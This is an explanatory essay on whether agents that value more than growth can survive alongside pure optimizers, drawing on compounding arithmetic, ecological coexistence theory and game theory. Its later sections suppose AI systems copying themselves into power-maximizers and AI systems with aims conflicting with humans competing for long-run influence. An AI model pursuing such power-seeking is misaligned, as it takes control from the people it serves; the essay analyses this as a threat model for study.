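# Can value-rich agents coexist with pure optimizers without a central enforcer?

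## Why might agents that value more than growth be driven out?

Some agents use part of their resources for things other than acquiring more. People, for example, take holidays, learn instruments and look after friends. Other agents could, in principle, put all their resources into growth. Economists, biologists and writers on the long-term future have studied versions of the question of whether agents that value more than growth can survive alongside pure optimizers when no authority limits the competition.

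A *value-rich agent* wants things other than its own growth, such as leisure, art or relationships, and spends resources on them at some point. A *pure optimizer* values only growth and spends all its resources on it. Some writers call pure optimizers "locusts". An agent is anything that holds resources and chooses how to use them, so either kind can be a person, a firm, a state, an AI system or a civilization.

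Suppose two families, the Moores and the Grants, own bakeries of the same size on the same street. The Moores spend some of their profit on music lessons and a month by the sea, while the Grants put all of theirs into new ovens and branches. Real families like the Grants only approximate a pure optimizer, since people who save that much usually want a comfortable old age or a legacy. Writers on the far future use a larger example, in which two civilizations begin to spread through empty space at about the same time. One turns the star systems it reaches into homes for large numbers of people with rich and happy lives. The other wants only to expand, and uses each system to reach the next.

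### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that each bakery earns 5% a year on its capital and that the Moores spend a fifth of that return. Their capital then grows at 4% a year and the Grants' at 5%. If growth compounds continuously, the ratio of the Moores' holdings to the Grants' after *t* years is its starting value multiplied by e^(−0.01*t*). It halves every 0.693/0.01 years, or about every 69 years. (If the return arrives once a year the figure is 72.)

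An agent that earns a return *r* and spends a fraction *s* of it falls behind one that reinvests everything at the rate *g* = *sr*, so the ratio of their holdings halves every 0.693/*g* years. Spending less slows this decline but doesn't stop it. If the Moores spent only a fiftieth of their return, the gap in growth rates would be 0.1 percentage points, and their holdings would take about 6,900 years to fall to a thousandth of their former size relative to the Grants'. That is longer than recorded history and doesn't matter to someone running a bakery, but it is a short time for a civilization that settles a galaxy, since light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

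The difference in growth rates is enough to shrink the Moores' share of capital towards zero, even though nobody attacks them and they grow richer throughout. Over the 69 years in which the ratio of their capital to the Grants' halves, the Moores' capital rises sixteenfold while the Grants' rises thirty-two-fold. Theft and war could make matters worse for the Moores.

The result depends on four assumptions, and most of the case for coexistence consists of attacks on one or another of them.

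The Moores are driven out only if the gap is permanent. They must keep spending every year, and the spending must do nothing for the business. If a month by the sea makes them better bakers, they recover some of the cost. If they put off all their holidays until the street has no more room for branches, they don't fall behind in the meantime. If a gap of one percentage point closes after a century, the ratio falls to 37% of its starting value and then stops falling.

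The argument also assumes that values pass faithfully from each generation to the next. Suppose that every year a thousandth of the Grants' wealth goes to heirs who love music, and that no wealth moves the other way. If the music lovers' wealth grows one percentage point a year more slowly, their share of the total settles at 0.1/1, or 10%, where their gains from conversion balance their losses from slower growth. Values can also drift the other way, since people who pursue money for the sake of something else sometimes come to want the money itself, and this adds to the value-rich side's losses.

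For agents that value more than growth to be driven out, competition must continue without end. A race for territory stops when the territory runs out, and if owners can then hold what they have with little effort, their shares may last.

Finally, the Moores must gain nothing from being rare. The calculation gives them a 4% return whether they own half the bakeries or one in a million. If customers would pay extra for the last shop that sold a certain kind of bread, the Moores' return would rise as their share fell, and the gap could close before they disappeared. Ecologists have worked out how large such an advantage must be for a weaker competitor to persist.

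### Where the worry comes from

The space version of this argument goes back to the economist Robin Hanson, who asked in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) how settlers would behave at the leading edge of a colonization wave that had been spreading for a very long time. Whatever the founders wanted, the settlers still at the edge would be those who kept up the highest sustainable average speed. The argument requires that settlers' values vary or mutate, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the wave has enough room for selection to work. Hanson described these assumptions as commonly considered and granted that other reasonable ones exist. In his essay *The Great Filter*, he makes the same point in terms of growth, arguing that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to reproduce end up outnumbered.

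Hanson was arguing against a more hopeful tradition among astronomers, who had also appealed to selection but reached the opposite conclusion. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that in a finite galaxy only civilizations that replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they had settled much territory. These arguments hold only if there are very few exceptions, because one expanding lineage that avoided destroying itself would in time hold most of the territory. In the passage that Hanson quotes, Sagan and Newman themselves required peaceable habits to hold "with very high precision" for every state and every individual.

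The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the evolutionary side of the problem in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he restated its premise that there is no firm reason to suppose evolutionary pressure always pushes in desirable directions, and that some paths could end in radically dystopian outcomes.

A decade later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the worry a popular name, Moloch, after the ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) uses the god to represent competition that destroys whatever people care about. In a passage reproduced on the discussion site LessWrong, Alexander imagines a contest to maximize some quantity, in which competitors get a chance to improve their score by giving up another value: "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Everyone's relative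 position ends up about the same as before, but everyone is worse off in absolute terms. The process repeats until there is nothing left to trade away.

Alexander's description conflates two processes that call for different remedies. In an arms race, all the competitors lose and would welcome an enforceable agreement to stop. If the Moores and the Grants each open on Sundays only because the other does, and sell no more bread over the week as a result, both gain by agreeing to close. Even a pure optimizer would sign, because it would save a day's wages. The other process, which the growth-gap arithmetic describes, is replacement, in which one kind of agent gains exactly what another kind loses. A pure optimizer then has no reason to agree to anything that slows it down, and better communication or more trustworthy contracts will not give it one.

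More recent versions of the worry concern AI. In a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego, Beren Millidge described a future with perhaps trillions of AI systems that copy themselves quickly and expand until resources are scarce. The fear is that keeping the values their makers gave them would be too great a handicap, so they would all become near-identical maximizers of power and reproduction. Millidge doubts that competition has this effect and points out that plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet many types survive. This is evidence against uniformity, but much weaker evidence that leisure or art would survive, since plankton presumably value nothing, and a world could hold many kinds of competitors that all cared only about growth.

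### Pure optimizers and paperclip maximizers

Discussions of AI often feature a paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is easy to confuse with a pure optimizer because both would gather resources relentlessly, but the paperclip maximizer gathers them in order to use them. If it could burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, it would consider that burnt matter can no longer become paperclips. A pure optimizer would do it whenever that increased its growth.

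This difference affects what a value-rich agent can hope for from its rival. A civilization that wants music and a machine that wants paperclips both lose when a race between them destroys resources, so they have something to bargain over. The machine also falls behind a pure optimizer once it starts making paperclips, because steel bent into paperclips earns no return. The Moores fall behind the Grants for the same reason. A goal therefore gives no competitive advantage merely by being odd or worthless. The advantage in the arithmetic belongs to agents that want nothing except growth, and how often such agents would arise is a separate question.

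### Workers, values and the things valued

People sometimes mistake "human values cannot compete" for a claim about jobs. To avoid this, writers on advanced AI distinguish the labour that gets something done, the values that direct the labour, and the thing valued. Suppose a retired violinist funds a youth orchestra with income from her shares in a company. The company's employees supply the labour, her values determine how the income is spent, and the orchestra is what she values. Her inability to do any job in the company does not harm the orchestra.

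Once machines can do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, people will be unable to compete as workers, but their values could still compete. Each person might own an AI system that earned money and guarded property as effectively as any rival's, and might spend the proceeds on pursuits of no economic use. This assumes that human values can be transferred to a machine intact, which is open to doubt. Conversely, a superb worker serving a pure optimizer is competitive, even though the worker's own values may have no influence on what the work is used for.

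Such an arrangement could slow growth in two ways. First, making an AI system pursue its owner's aims may take extra effort, which researchers call an alignment tax. If training a system to care about beauty is harder than training it to collect money, owners who love beauty must spend more on training. Better engineering could in principle eliminate this extra effort. Second, the values themselves limit growth, even when an AI system follows them perfectly. An agent that refuses to lie or steal gives up some profitable moves, one that protects frail human bodies has more to defend, and one that pays for orchestras has less to reinvest. The growth gap that matters for coexistence is the part that remains after the engineering problem is solved.

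### What counts as surviving

Value-rich agents could be said to survive if they keep some absolute amount of resources, keep a stable share, or hold most of the resources in the future. In the bakery example, the Moores survive in only the first of these senses. If the families start with equal capital and the one-point gap lasts 693 years, the Moores' capital grows more than a trillionfold, but their share of the joint total falls from a half to about a tenth of one per cent.

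No real economy could grow at such rates for so long. Once the total stock of land, energy or matter is fixed, an agent's holdings halve each time its share does, so an agent whose share keeps halving eventually has too little to survive. Rising wealth in an expanding economy is therefore poor evidence that an agent will be safe once growth stops.

*Coexistence*, in the ecologists' sense, means that each type recovers after becoming rare, so neither is driven out. Their shares don't have to stay constant. Value-rich agents might fall from 30% to 2%, climb back to 10%, fall again, and still count as coexisting. Being wealthy at one moment isn't enough, because the Moores are rich at the end of their 693 years but still losing ground. A type that coexists may also hold little of the future, since it could always recover without ever exceeding a hundredth of the total.

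How much that matters depends on what one hopes for. A hundredth of a galaxy can be enough for someone who wants music to exist somewhere. But for someone who thinks twice as many happy lives are twice as good, that outcome loses 99% of what was possible, and an even split with pure optimizers is half as good as having everything.

### Singletons and central enforcers

One way to stop the decline is to give someone the power to limit the competition. Bostrom calls the most complete arrangement of this kind a *singleton*, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". By his definition, its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies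 were within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

The term "singleton" covers more than world government. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify, and so could a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went unnoticed. Bostrom also counts cases without a ruler. All advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values. Or a moral code that required its followers to favour one another might spread until holdouts found it in their interest to join. If that code then coordinated behaviour across the whole world, its followers together would form a singleton.

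A *central enforcer* is one body able to impose limits on all competitors. A world state with a police force is both a central enforcer and a singleton. A self-enforcing moral code could amount to a singleton with no central enforcer, because its followers would monitor and punish violators themselves. Agents might also restrain one another through alliances too loose and partial to count as a single agency. So even if value-rich agents need some restraint on their rivals, one body may not have to impose it.

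## What must hold for a weaker competitor to persist?

The first biologists to test whether a weaker competitor can survive grew rival species together in the laboratory. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist G. F. Gause complained that hardly anyone since Darwin had tried to find out what that struggle consisted of. Gause grew three species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, in tubes of liquid containing bacteria and yeast. On its own, each species multiplied until its numbers levelled off. *P. caudatum* died out when Gause put it in a tube with *P. aurelia*, but it survived alongside *P. bursaria*. Diet explains the difference. According to *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a Macmillan textbook figure of the results, *P. aurelia* ate mostly the same floating bacteria as *P. caudatum*, whereas *P. bursaria* ate mostly yeast.

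Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov, in *The influence of biologically conditioned media* (1934), found that *P. caudatum*, the species that died out, multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but tolerated waste products less well. *P. caudatum* had the advantage where success depended on using up food quickly, and *P. aurelia* had it where success depended on surviving in fouled water. In the bakery arithmetic, the faster grower always won because nothing limited how large either business could become. When growth is limited, speed is only one of the things that matter.

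Ecologists generalized Gause's result into the *competitive exclusion principle*. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, state that the number of consumer species that stably coexist can't exceed the number of resources they depend on. Each species has some level of resources at which its population holds steady. If two species share a single resource, the one that can live on less keeps eating until too little remains for the other.

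The principle alone is of little use to the Moores. They need a quantitative model to work out how different from the Grants they must be, and how large a handicap a given difference can offset.

### Two bakeries on a crowded street

Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka worked out the standard model of two competitors in the 1920s and early 1930s. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, use a version that, with N for the size of each population, reads:

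dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Each r is the rate at which a type grows when it has plenty of room. Each K is a *carrying capacity*, the number at which a type living alone would stop growing. The coefficients a₁₂ and a₂₁ measure how strongly each type limits the other's growth. If a₂₁ is 0, type 1 has no effect on type 2. If it is 1, an extra member of type 1 slows type 2's growth as much as an extra member of type 2 would.

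Suppose the street has a limited number of customers, enough for the Grants to keep 100 ovens going if they traded alone. The Moores, trading alone, could keep only 80 going, because they spend a fifth of what their ovens earn on music and the seaside. The two shops sell much the same bread, but each has some customers who seldom use the other. An extra Grant oven therefore slows the Moores' growth only 0.7 times as much as an extra Moore oven would, and the same is true in reverse.

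Whether the Moores can persist depends on whether they can grow when they have almost no ovens. If the Grants fill the street with their 100 ovens and N₂ is close to zero, the Moores' growth rate is r₂ × (1 − 0.7 × 100/80), or 0.125r₂. This is positive, so they recover. If the Grants instead fell to a single oven beside 80 Moore ovens, they would grow at about r₁ × (1 − 0.7 × 80/100), or 0.44r₁. Each type can grow from very small numbers while the other is established, so together they meet the *invasion criterion* for coexistence. "Invasion" here means only that a rare type increases among a common one.

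The two families settle at the point where both stop growing:

N₁ = (100 − 0.7 × 80)/(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 86

N₂ = (80 − 0.7 × 100)/(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 20

The Moores still spend a fifth of their earnings on holidays every year, but they no longer fall behind. As their business shrinks, more of their competition comes from Grant ovens, each of which holds them back less than one of their own would. At about 20 ovens, the weaker competition exactly offsets their holiday spending.

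If the two shops sold more similar bread and the coefficient were 0.9, the Moores' growth rate when rare would be r₂ × (1 − 0.9 × 100/80), or −0.125r₂. If r₂ were 5% a year, a small Moore business would halve about every 111 years until it disappeared, leaving the Grants with 100 ovens. With a coefficient of 0.7, the same small business would double about every 111 years.

The general rule follows from the invasion criterion. The Moores recover only if their carrying capacity is larger than the Grants' capacity multiplied by the overlap, which ecologists write as ρ. If the Moores spend a share *s* of their resources, and this lowers their capacity in the same proportion, they need 1 − *s* > ρ, or

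*s* < 1 − ρ.

In this model, then, the share that a value-rich agent can afford to spend is less than one minus the overlap. At an overlap of 0.7 it can spend anything under 30%, at 0.9 anything under 10%, and at 0.99 anything under 1%. Staying within the limit guarantees survival but not a large share, as the figures for an overlap of 0.7 show:

| Moores' spending | Moores' ovens | Grants' ovens | Moores' share of the total |
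|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 59 | 50% |
| 10% | 39 | 73 | 35% |
| 20% | 20 | 86 | 19% |
| 25% | 10 | 93 | 10% |
| 30% | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Each extra percentage point of spending lowers the Moores' capacity by one oven, but they end up with about two fewer ovens because the Grants expand as the Moores shrink.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect how long the outcome takes, but not what it is. A family that opens new ovens slowly ends up no worse off, provided it can support as many of them. The rule therefore depends heavily on the assumption that spending a fifth lowers capacity by a fifth. In models that track resources explicitly, spending raises the amount each agent needs to survive, and the loss of capacity can be much smaller than a fifth where income far exceeds basic needs, or much larger where agents barely get by.

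### Overlap and competitive ability

The bakery rule assumes that the two families harm each other equally. The ecologist Peter Chesson found a condition that doesn't need this assumption. His *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* separates how much two types compete from how good each is at competing. The first is the *niche overlap*, ρ, which runs from 0 for types that don't affect each other to 1 for types that limit each other as strongly as they limit themselves. The second is the *fitness ratio*, κ, which is one type's competitive ability divided by the other's. "Fitness" here describes a whole type in a particular setting, not how many offspring one individual has.

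Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, give formulas for both. Rewritten in terms of carrying capacities, they are:

ρ = √(a₁₂ × a₂₁)

κ = (K₂/K₁) × √(a₁₂/a₂₁)

This κ is the fitness of type 2 relative to type 1. Type 2 competes well if it has a high carrying capacity, and if it harms type 1 more than type 1 harms it. The two types coexist when

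ρ < κ < 1/ρ.

In Chesson's example, with an overlap of 2/3, one type can be up to 1.5 times as fit as the other without excluding it. The permitted range narrows toward exact equality as ρ approaches 1, and widens as ρ approaches 0 until a type can survive almost any handicap. In the bakery example the harm is equal, so κ is 80/100, or 0.8, which is within the range when ρ is 0.7 but not when ρ is 0.9.

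The Moores can persist even at the higher overlap if the harm is unequal in their favor. Suppose that their customers are unusually loyal and the Grants' customers are not, so that a₂₁ is 0.75 and a₁₂ is 1.08. The overlap is still √(0.75 × 1.08) = 0.9, but κ rises from 0.8 to 0.96. The Moores now persist with about 26 ovens to the Grants' 72. They still spend a fifth of their resources, whereas under the simple rule they could persist at this overlap only by spending less than a tenth.

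Loyal customers are an example of an *equalizing mechanism*, which brings the fitness ratio closer to 1. A predator that mostly eats the dominant species has the same effect in nature. A *stabilizing mechanism* makes a type limit itself more than it limits its rival, which lowers the overlap. The most familiar case is resource partitioning, in which competitors depend on different foods, places or times. Chesson (2000) introduced the distinction in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* and argued that stabilizing mechanisms are essential for stable coexistence. Equalizing mechanisms reduce how much stabilization a weaker competitor needs, but they can't replace it.

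Stabilization appears in data as a growth rate that rises when a type becomes rare. A type with a larger handicap needs more stabilization to persist. *A niche for neutrality* (Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine, 2007) illustrates this with a model of annual plants in which each plant suppresses the other species 0.55 times as strongly as its own. A species with a fecundity of 8.1 survives beside one with a fecundity of 11.9. When the weaker species has a fecundity of 7.2 and the stronger 12.8, the same niche difference is too small and the weaker species disappears.

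### Why equal ability is not enough

Value-rich agents would not be safe under complete overlap even if their spending put them at no competitive disadvantage, so that κ was exactly 1. Chesson's condition would become 1 < 1 < 1, which is false. If both families have a capacity of 100 ovens and both coefficients are 1, any division that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, whether it is 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. Competition neither favors one family nor restores an earlier division. A fire or a lucky recipe moves the division a little, further accidents move it again, and eventually one family reaches zero. Ecologists call this *neutral drift*, and Chesson describes it as a random walk to extinction.

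Badali and Zilman calculated how long such a walk takes when births and deaths happen at random. With complete overlap, the average time until one type disappears grows as a power of the population size. With any less overlap, it also has a part that grows exponentially and dominates in large populations. For example, a single population with no competitors and capacity K lasts for a time roughly proportional to e^K/K, so raising K from 50 to 100 makes it last more than 10²¹ times as long. Under a power law, the same doubling might make it last two or four times as long. The exponential part fades smoothly as the overlap becomes complete, so a very slight niche difference protects only very large populations.

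For agents, the relevant size is the number of units that can succeed or fail separately. Value-rich wealth spread over ten million households would hardly drift, while the same wealth in three firms could vanish through a few bad decisions, even if the firms satisfied the invasion criterion. Badali and Zilman also found that a newcomer's chance of establishing itself falls linearly as the overlap rises, and depends only weakly on the size of the population it enters. A type that grows when rare is likely to recover, but a small group of survivors can still die out by chance.

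Some ecologists think that many real communities are close to this neutral case. In their theory, drift eliminates species, and immigration and the evolution of new species replace them. On the street, the Grants' music-loving heirs would be a similar source of replacements. They could preserve some value-rich wealth without helping any particular value-rich family to recover.

### What plants in the field show

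Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009), in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, tested whether niche differences keep competitors together outside the laboratory. They studied ten annual plant species that grow on serpentine, a harsh soil, in California. The experiment used 110 circular plots, according to Pacific Standard's *A Question of Biodiversity*. In some of them, the researchers sowed equal weights of seed from each species, collected the seed at the end of the season and sowed the next generation in the proportions the plants had produced.

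In other plots, the researchers removed the effect of niche differences. Because they couldn't do this by altering the plants, they measured how well each species germinated, survived and set seed, then used a population model to calculate how fast each would have multiplied if every plant had limited its own species and its competitors equally. They sowed the next generation in the proportions those rates would have produced. All the communities started each year with the same total weight of seed, so only the mix of species differed.

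The model predicted that, without niche differences, the species' growth rates would differ by several orders of magnitude. One species, a sage, would make up 99.9% of the community within 15 years, or within 29 years by a second method. When the researchers imposed these growth rates in the field for two generations, Shannon diversity was a third lower than in plots where niche differences still operated. This measure rises with the number of species and with how evenly the community is divided among them. In a separate set of plots, the researchers varied how common each species was. Niche differences raised a species' growth rate when it became rare.

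The last result is the most direct evidence for the theory because, unlike the fall in diversity, it doesn't depend on the model's ability to remove niches. Levine told Pacific Standard that about 10% of colleagues didn't believe removing them was possible. Two generations are also too few to see a species disappear. Still, the plants looked much alike, and the differences Levine thought important were modest, such as how deep the roots went and how late in the year each species kept growing.

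Exclusion can be much slower than the sage's takeover. Adler, Ellner and Levine (2010), in *Coexistence of perennial plants*, used long-term records to model four species in sagebrush steppe, a dry grassland with shrubs. With niche differences, all four species increased when rare. Without them, three declined when rare and went extinct in the simulations. The remaining species, a grass, took 300 to 400 years to exclude the others because the differences in fitness were small. Someone who watched this grassland for a century could easily have concluded that the losing species were safe, as could someone watching a street where the Moores spent very little.

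The simulations also show that a species can pass the invasion criterion and still not persist indefinitely. All four species passed it when niche differences were present, but only three persisted indefinitely once the model included random variation.

*Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) reviews measurements from several other communities, which vary widely. In five grasslands of western North America, the fitness ratio between competitors averaged 1.5 and the overlap averaged 0.29, which by Chesson's condition would allow a ratio of about 3.4. Among freshwater or marine algae grown in laboratory vessels, overlaps ranged from about 0.65 to more than 1, and only about half the species should have been able to coexist. Two studies of annual plants on Californian serpentine implied that most pairs couldn't coexist, but both measured competition at a single time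 and place, so they missed any help the plants got from variation in weather or soil. These overlaps can't be carried over to firms or AI systems, but they show that the overlap, on which the spending rule depends, can differ greatly between systems.

Without niche differences, the theory predicts that the weaker competitor will be excluded, but it may still survive nearby. For *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, Johnson and Williams (2020) grew sea blush, a wildflower native to western Canada, in pots with corn salad, a relative from Eurasia, varying the number of neighbours and the amount of water. In both wet and dry conditions, their model predicted that sea blush would exclude corn salad, because it was fitter and the two had no stabilizing niche differences. Yet both species grow in the same remnants of oak savanna, though seldom side by side.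 Johnson and Williams suggest that differences between patches of ground allow corn salad to persist. A type can therefore lose wherever it competes directly and still persist in the wider area.

### Criticisms of the theory

Barabás and colleagues argue that Chesson's stabilization and competitive advantage are summaries of species' growth rates, rather than separate forces that an ecologist could measure and weigh against each other. In the version of the theory for several species, stabilization is the average of the species' growth rates when rare, after a correction for differences in sensitivity. Each species' competitive advantage is the difference between its own rate and that average. Two species with rates of 10 and 10 have the same average as two with rates of 21 and −1, but only the first pair coexists, because one species in the second pair declines when rare. An ecologist must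 know the growth rates to calculate the summaries, and can already tell from those rates whether the species coexist.

Barabás and colleagues also deny that competitive advantage is a fixed property of an organism. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors but loses to paper, so nobody can rank it without knowing its opponent. If they are right, the question "how competitive are human values?" can be answered only for a particular rival in a particular environment.

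Song and colleagues make a related criticism of the two-species version. They show that changing one trait nearly always alters both the overlap and the fitness ratio. In one of their models, resources lie along a line and are most plentiful in the middle, and each type has a preferred point on the line. Suppose a pure optimizer sits at the middle and a value-rich agent moves one unit away to avoid it. With one set of widths for the supply and the agents' diets, the overlap falls to 0.78, which helps the agent, but the fitness ratio falls to 0.67 because resources are scarcer there, and the agent disappears. If the supply is four times as wide, the same move lowers the fitness ratio only to 0.90, and the agent survives because its new position still has enough resources.

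The same reasoning shows why very small differences rarely let a weaker competitor persist. Suppose two types are identical, and one then changes by a small amount *d*. Its fitness generally changes in proportion to *d*, but the overlap falls only in proportion to *d*², because the overlap starts at its maximum and a smooth curve is almost flat near a maximum. If *d* is 0.01, fitness changes by on the order of 1% and overlap falls by on the order of 0.01%. Stable coexistence therefore requires a substantial difference, except in special cases where the change doesn't affect fitness.

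This criticism affects the rule about spending, because the bakery example assumed an overlap of 0.7 and varied the Moores' spending separately. A month by the sea lowers the Moores' capacity but doesn't bring them any customers the Grants can't reach. If a love of music is the only difference between the two families, the overlap is 1 and no level of permanent spending is safe. The Moores need a second difference, in what they sell or where they sell it, and it must bring in enough to cover what they spend on it and on the music.

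The invasion criterion has exceptions. Some populations can grow only above a threshold size, which ecologists call an Allee effect. Barabás and colleagues describe a model with two such types, in which neither can recover from rarity but both persist if they start out numerous. Value-rich agents might be in this position if, for example, musicians needed an audience of a certain size. They would fail the criterion but could persist as long as no disaster made them rare. A newcomer can also meet the criterion by growing from small numbers, but then ruin the resident type it depends on and die out with it.

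With three or more types, the criterion becomes even less reliable. In a rock-paper-scissors community, each type can invade when one of the others is absent, but the populations may swing more and more widely until they approach extinction. Barabás and colleagues also describe three evenly spaced competitors that can't all coexist, even though each limits itself more than it limits either of the others. The middle one can't invade when both its neighbours are established, because together they leave it too little room. Similarly, a value-rich agent that could survive beside any one rival might fail beside several.

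### From organisms to agents

All these models treat the competitors as more or less fixed. Cui and colleagues consider only periods too short for new species to evolve. Chesson's measure of fitness assumes an area large enough that migration in and out doesn't matter, and the analysis leaves out how competitors directly obstruct or help one another. These simplifications are reasonable for grasses, but people, firms and AI systems can plan, imitate and redesign themselves, and they also trade and fight.

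An invasion growth rate measures how fast a rare type grows under present conditions. Unlike a plant, an agent can anticipate competition and accept slow growth now to gain a better position later. Planning also helps the established competitor. If the Grants foresee that the Moores will recover from 2 ovens to 20, they may buy the only flour mill first.

Imitation changes both of Chesson's quantities, the overlap and the fitness ratio. If the Grants notice that a rye loaf keeps the Moores' customers loyal, they can bake it too, and the overlap may rise from 0.7 to 0.9. The Moores' safe level of spending then falls from 30% to 10%. The Moores can also copy the Grants' ovens and bookkeeping, which brings the fitness ratio closer to 1. But if each side copies everything useful that the other does, the overlap approaches 1 while the fitness ratio rises no higher than 1 − *s*, because the Moores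 still pay for the holidays. Free imitation therefore removes the differences that protected the Moores without removing their disadvantage. To persist, they would need something that the Grants couldn't copy, such as ownership of a particular site.

A plant lineage may need many generations to evolve deeper roots, whereas a software agent might rewrite its methods in a day. The capacities and coefficients could then change faster than the populations do, so the populations might never reach a balance such as 86 and 20. Agents can also change what they want. If the Moores give up music to save the bakery, the family survives but is no longer a value-rich agent, a loss that counting ovens would not detect.

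Trade can turn competition into mutual support. If an extra oven at one shop helped the other, so that both coefficients were −0.2, the Grants would settle at about 121 ovens and the Moores at about 104. Both figures are higher than either family could reach alone, and the Moores would still be spending a fifth of their income. This works only if the Moores can offer something that the Grants can't get more easily by taking it.

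Fighting raises the coefficients. If the families sabotage each other and both coefficients rise to 1.5, the Moores' growth rate when rare is −0.875r₂ and the Grants' is −0.2r₁, so neither can recover from small numbers. Whichever family starts far enough ahead drives out the other. The Moores could keep out the more efficient Grants by filling the street first, but if the Grants filled it first, they would drive out the Moores, however little the Moores spent on music.

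## Can an agent compete now and spend on its values later?

Unlike plants, agents that plan can delay spending on their values until it no longer puts them at a disadvantage. The Moores would not fall behind if they saved as much as the Grants until the street was full, and only then started spending on music and the seaside. Carl Shulman has similarly argued that settlers in space could spread first and build good societies afterwards.

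The Moores can also buy more music in total by waiting. Suppose that the race for sites lasts a century, that capital earns 5% a year throughout, and that each family afterwards keeps its capital and lives on the income. If the Moores spend a fifth of their return from the start, their capital grows 55-fold, and over the century they spend about 13 times what they began with. If they spend nothing until the race ends, their capital grows 148-fold. Waiting therefore raises their later yearly income by almost five times their original capital, so they make up the spending they missed in about three years, although the people who gave up their holidays are dead by then.

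### Copying a rival

The AI researcher Paul Christiano named the general claim in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He was considering AI systems whose aims conflict with human ones. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Money, land and computing power are flexible because their owner can decide later how to use them.

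The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a method that guaranteed a win, the first player could make any opening move, then follow that method and win too. They can't both win, so the second player has no such method.

In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Jessica Taylor (2017) proved the result behind Christiano's assumption. In Taylor's games, each player chooses an action and the players then divide a prize. The shares add up to 1, and the rules treat everyone alike, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

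Suppose 90 of 100 players want a good future and the other 10 want something else. The 90 split into nine groups of 10, and each group independently copies the opponents' strategy, including any randomization. All ten groups are now in the same position, so each expects a tenth of the prize and the 90 players together expect 90%. More generally, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize. The coalition needs to know its opponents' strategy but doesn't need to understand why it works.

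A majority that doesn't divide so neatly can do worse than its size suggests. In one game, five players each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group then pays a dollar to everyone in the smaller one. If two players team up and one picks red while the other picks blue, the other three lose money as a group whatever they do. When the three split two and one, for example, the pair gains $3 on one member and loses $2 on the other. Two of the three can copy the pair and do equally well, but the third has to join one side, which makes that side the larger. Taylor's theorem guarantees a coalition of three out of five players only half the prize, not three-fifths.

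Minorities get no general guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which players share the prize only if they choose the action that most players choose. A majority can secretly agree on one action, picked at random from a long list, and take nearly all of the prize. This limits the theorem's relevance to coexistence, because the invasion criterion concerns a type that is already rare.

The prize must also have a fixed size. Suppose that two countries, A and B, are competing to control a continent, and each can gamble on a reckless technology that wins outright 60% of the time and otherwise ruins both. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and ruin at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and can gamble, wait or concede. If A waits, B has the same options, and if both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning. B would gamble, because gambling is worth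 1.8 to it (0.6 × 3) and waiting only 1.5 (0.5 × 3). A can foresee this, so it expects 1.8 from gambling, 1.2 from waiting (0.6 × 2) and 2 from conceding, and it concedes. A has the same technology as B but can't make the same threat, because A cares what happens if it loses.

Even in a game that meets every condition, copying a rival's strategy takes skill. Taylor notes that the best way to gather resources depends on facts such as an agent's location, so an agent has to adapt the strategy it copies to its own circumstances. The Grants may profit from a branch beside the station, but the Moores can't open theirs on the same plot. Taylor left how to adapt strategies in general for further work.

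### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments below Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI for many years, challenged the assumption. Dai thought people were treating it less as an assumption than as a goal for AI research to make true. Pursuing that goal makes sense only if it isn't too difficult and if flexible influence would get people most of what they want. Otherwise it might be better to gain a large enough lead to stop dangerous AI systems from arising, or to coordinate the world's governments to stop them. Either alternative would need something close to a central enforcer. Christiano replied that he meant the assumption as a premise for arguments, and that the research goal should have its own name.

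They also disagreed about people who care little for the distant future. Christiano had argued that their indifference gives rival AI systems only a one-time advantage, because such people start with a smaller stake in the long run but don't keep falling further behind. Dai called this "too glib". If people would decide on reflection that the distant future matters far more than they now think, they could lose much of what was possible through even a single loss. In the bakery arithmetic, a one-time loss is much less dangerous than a permanent gap in growth, but it could be any size. Christiano shared some of the concern, particularly that people would hand their resources to an AI system that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

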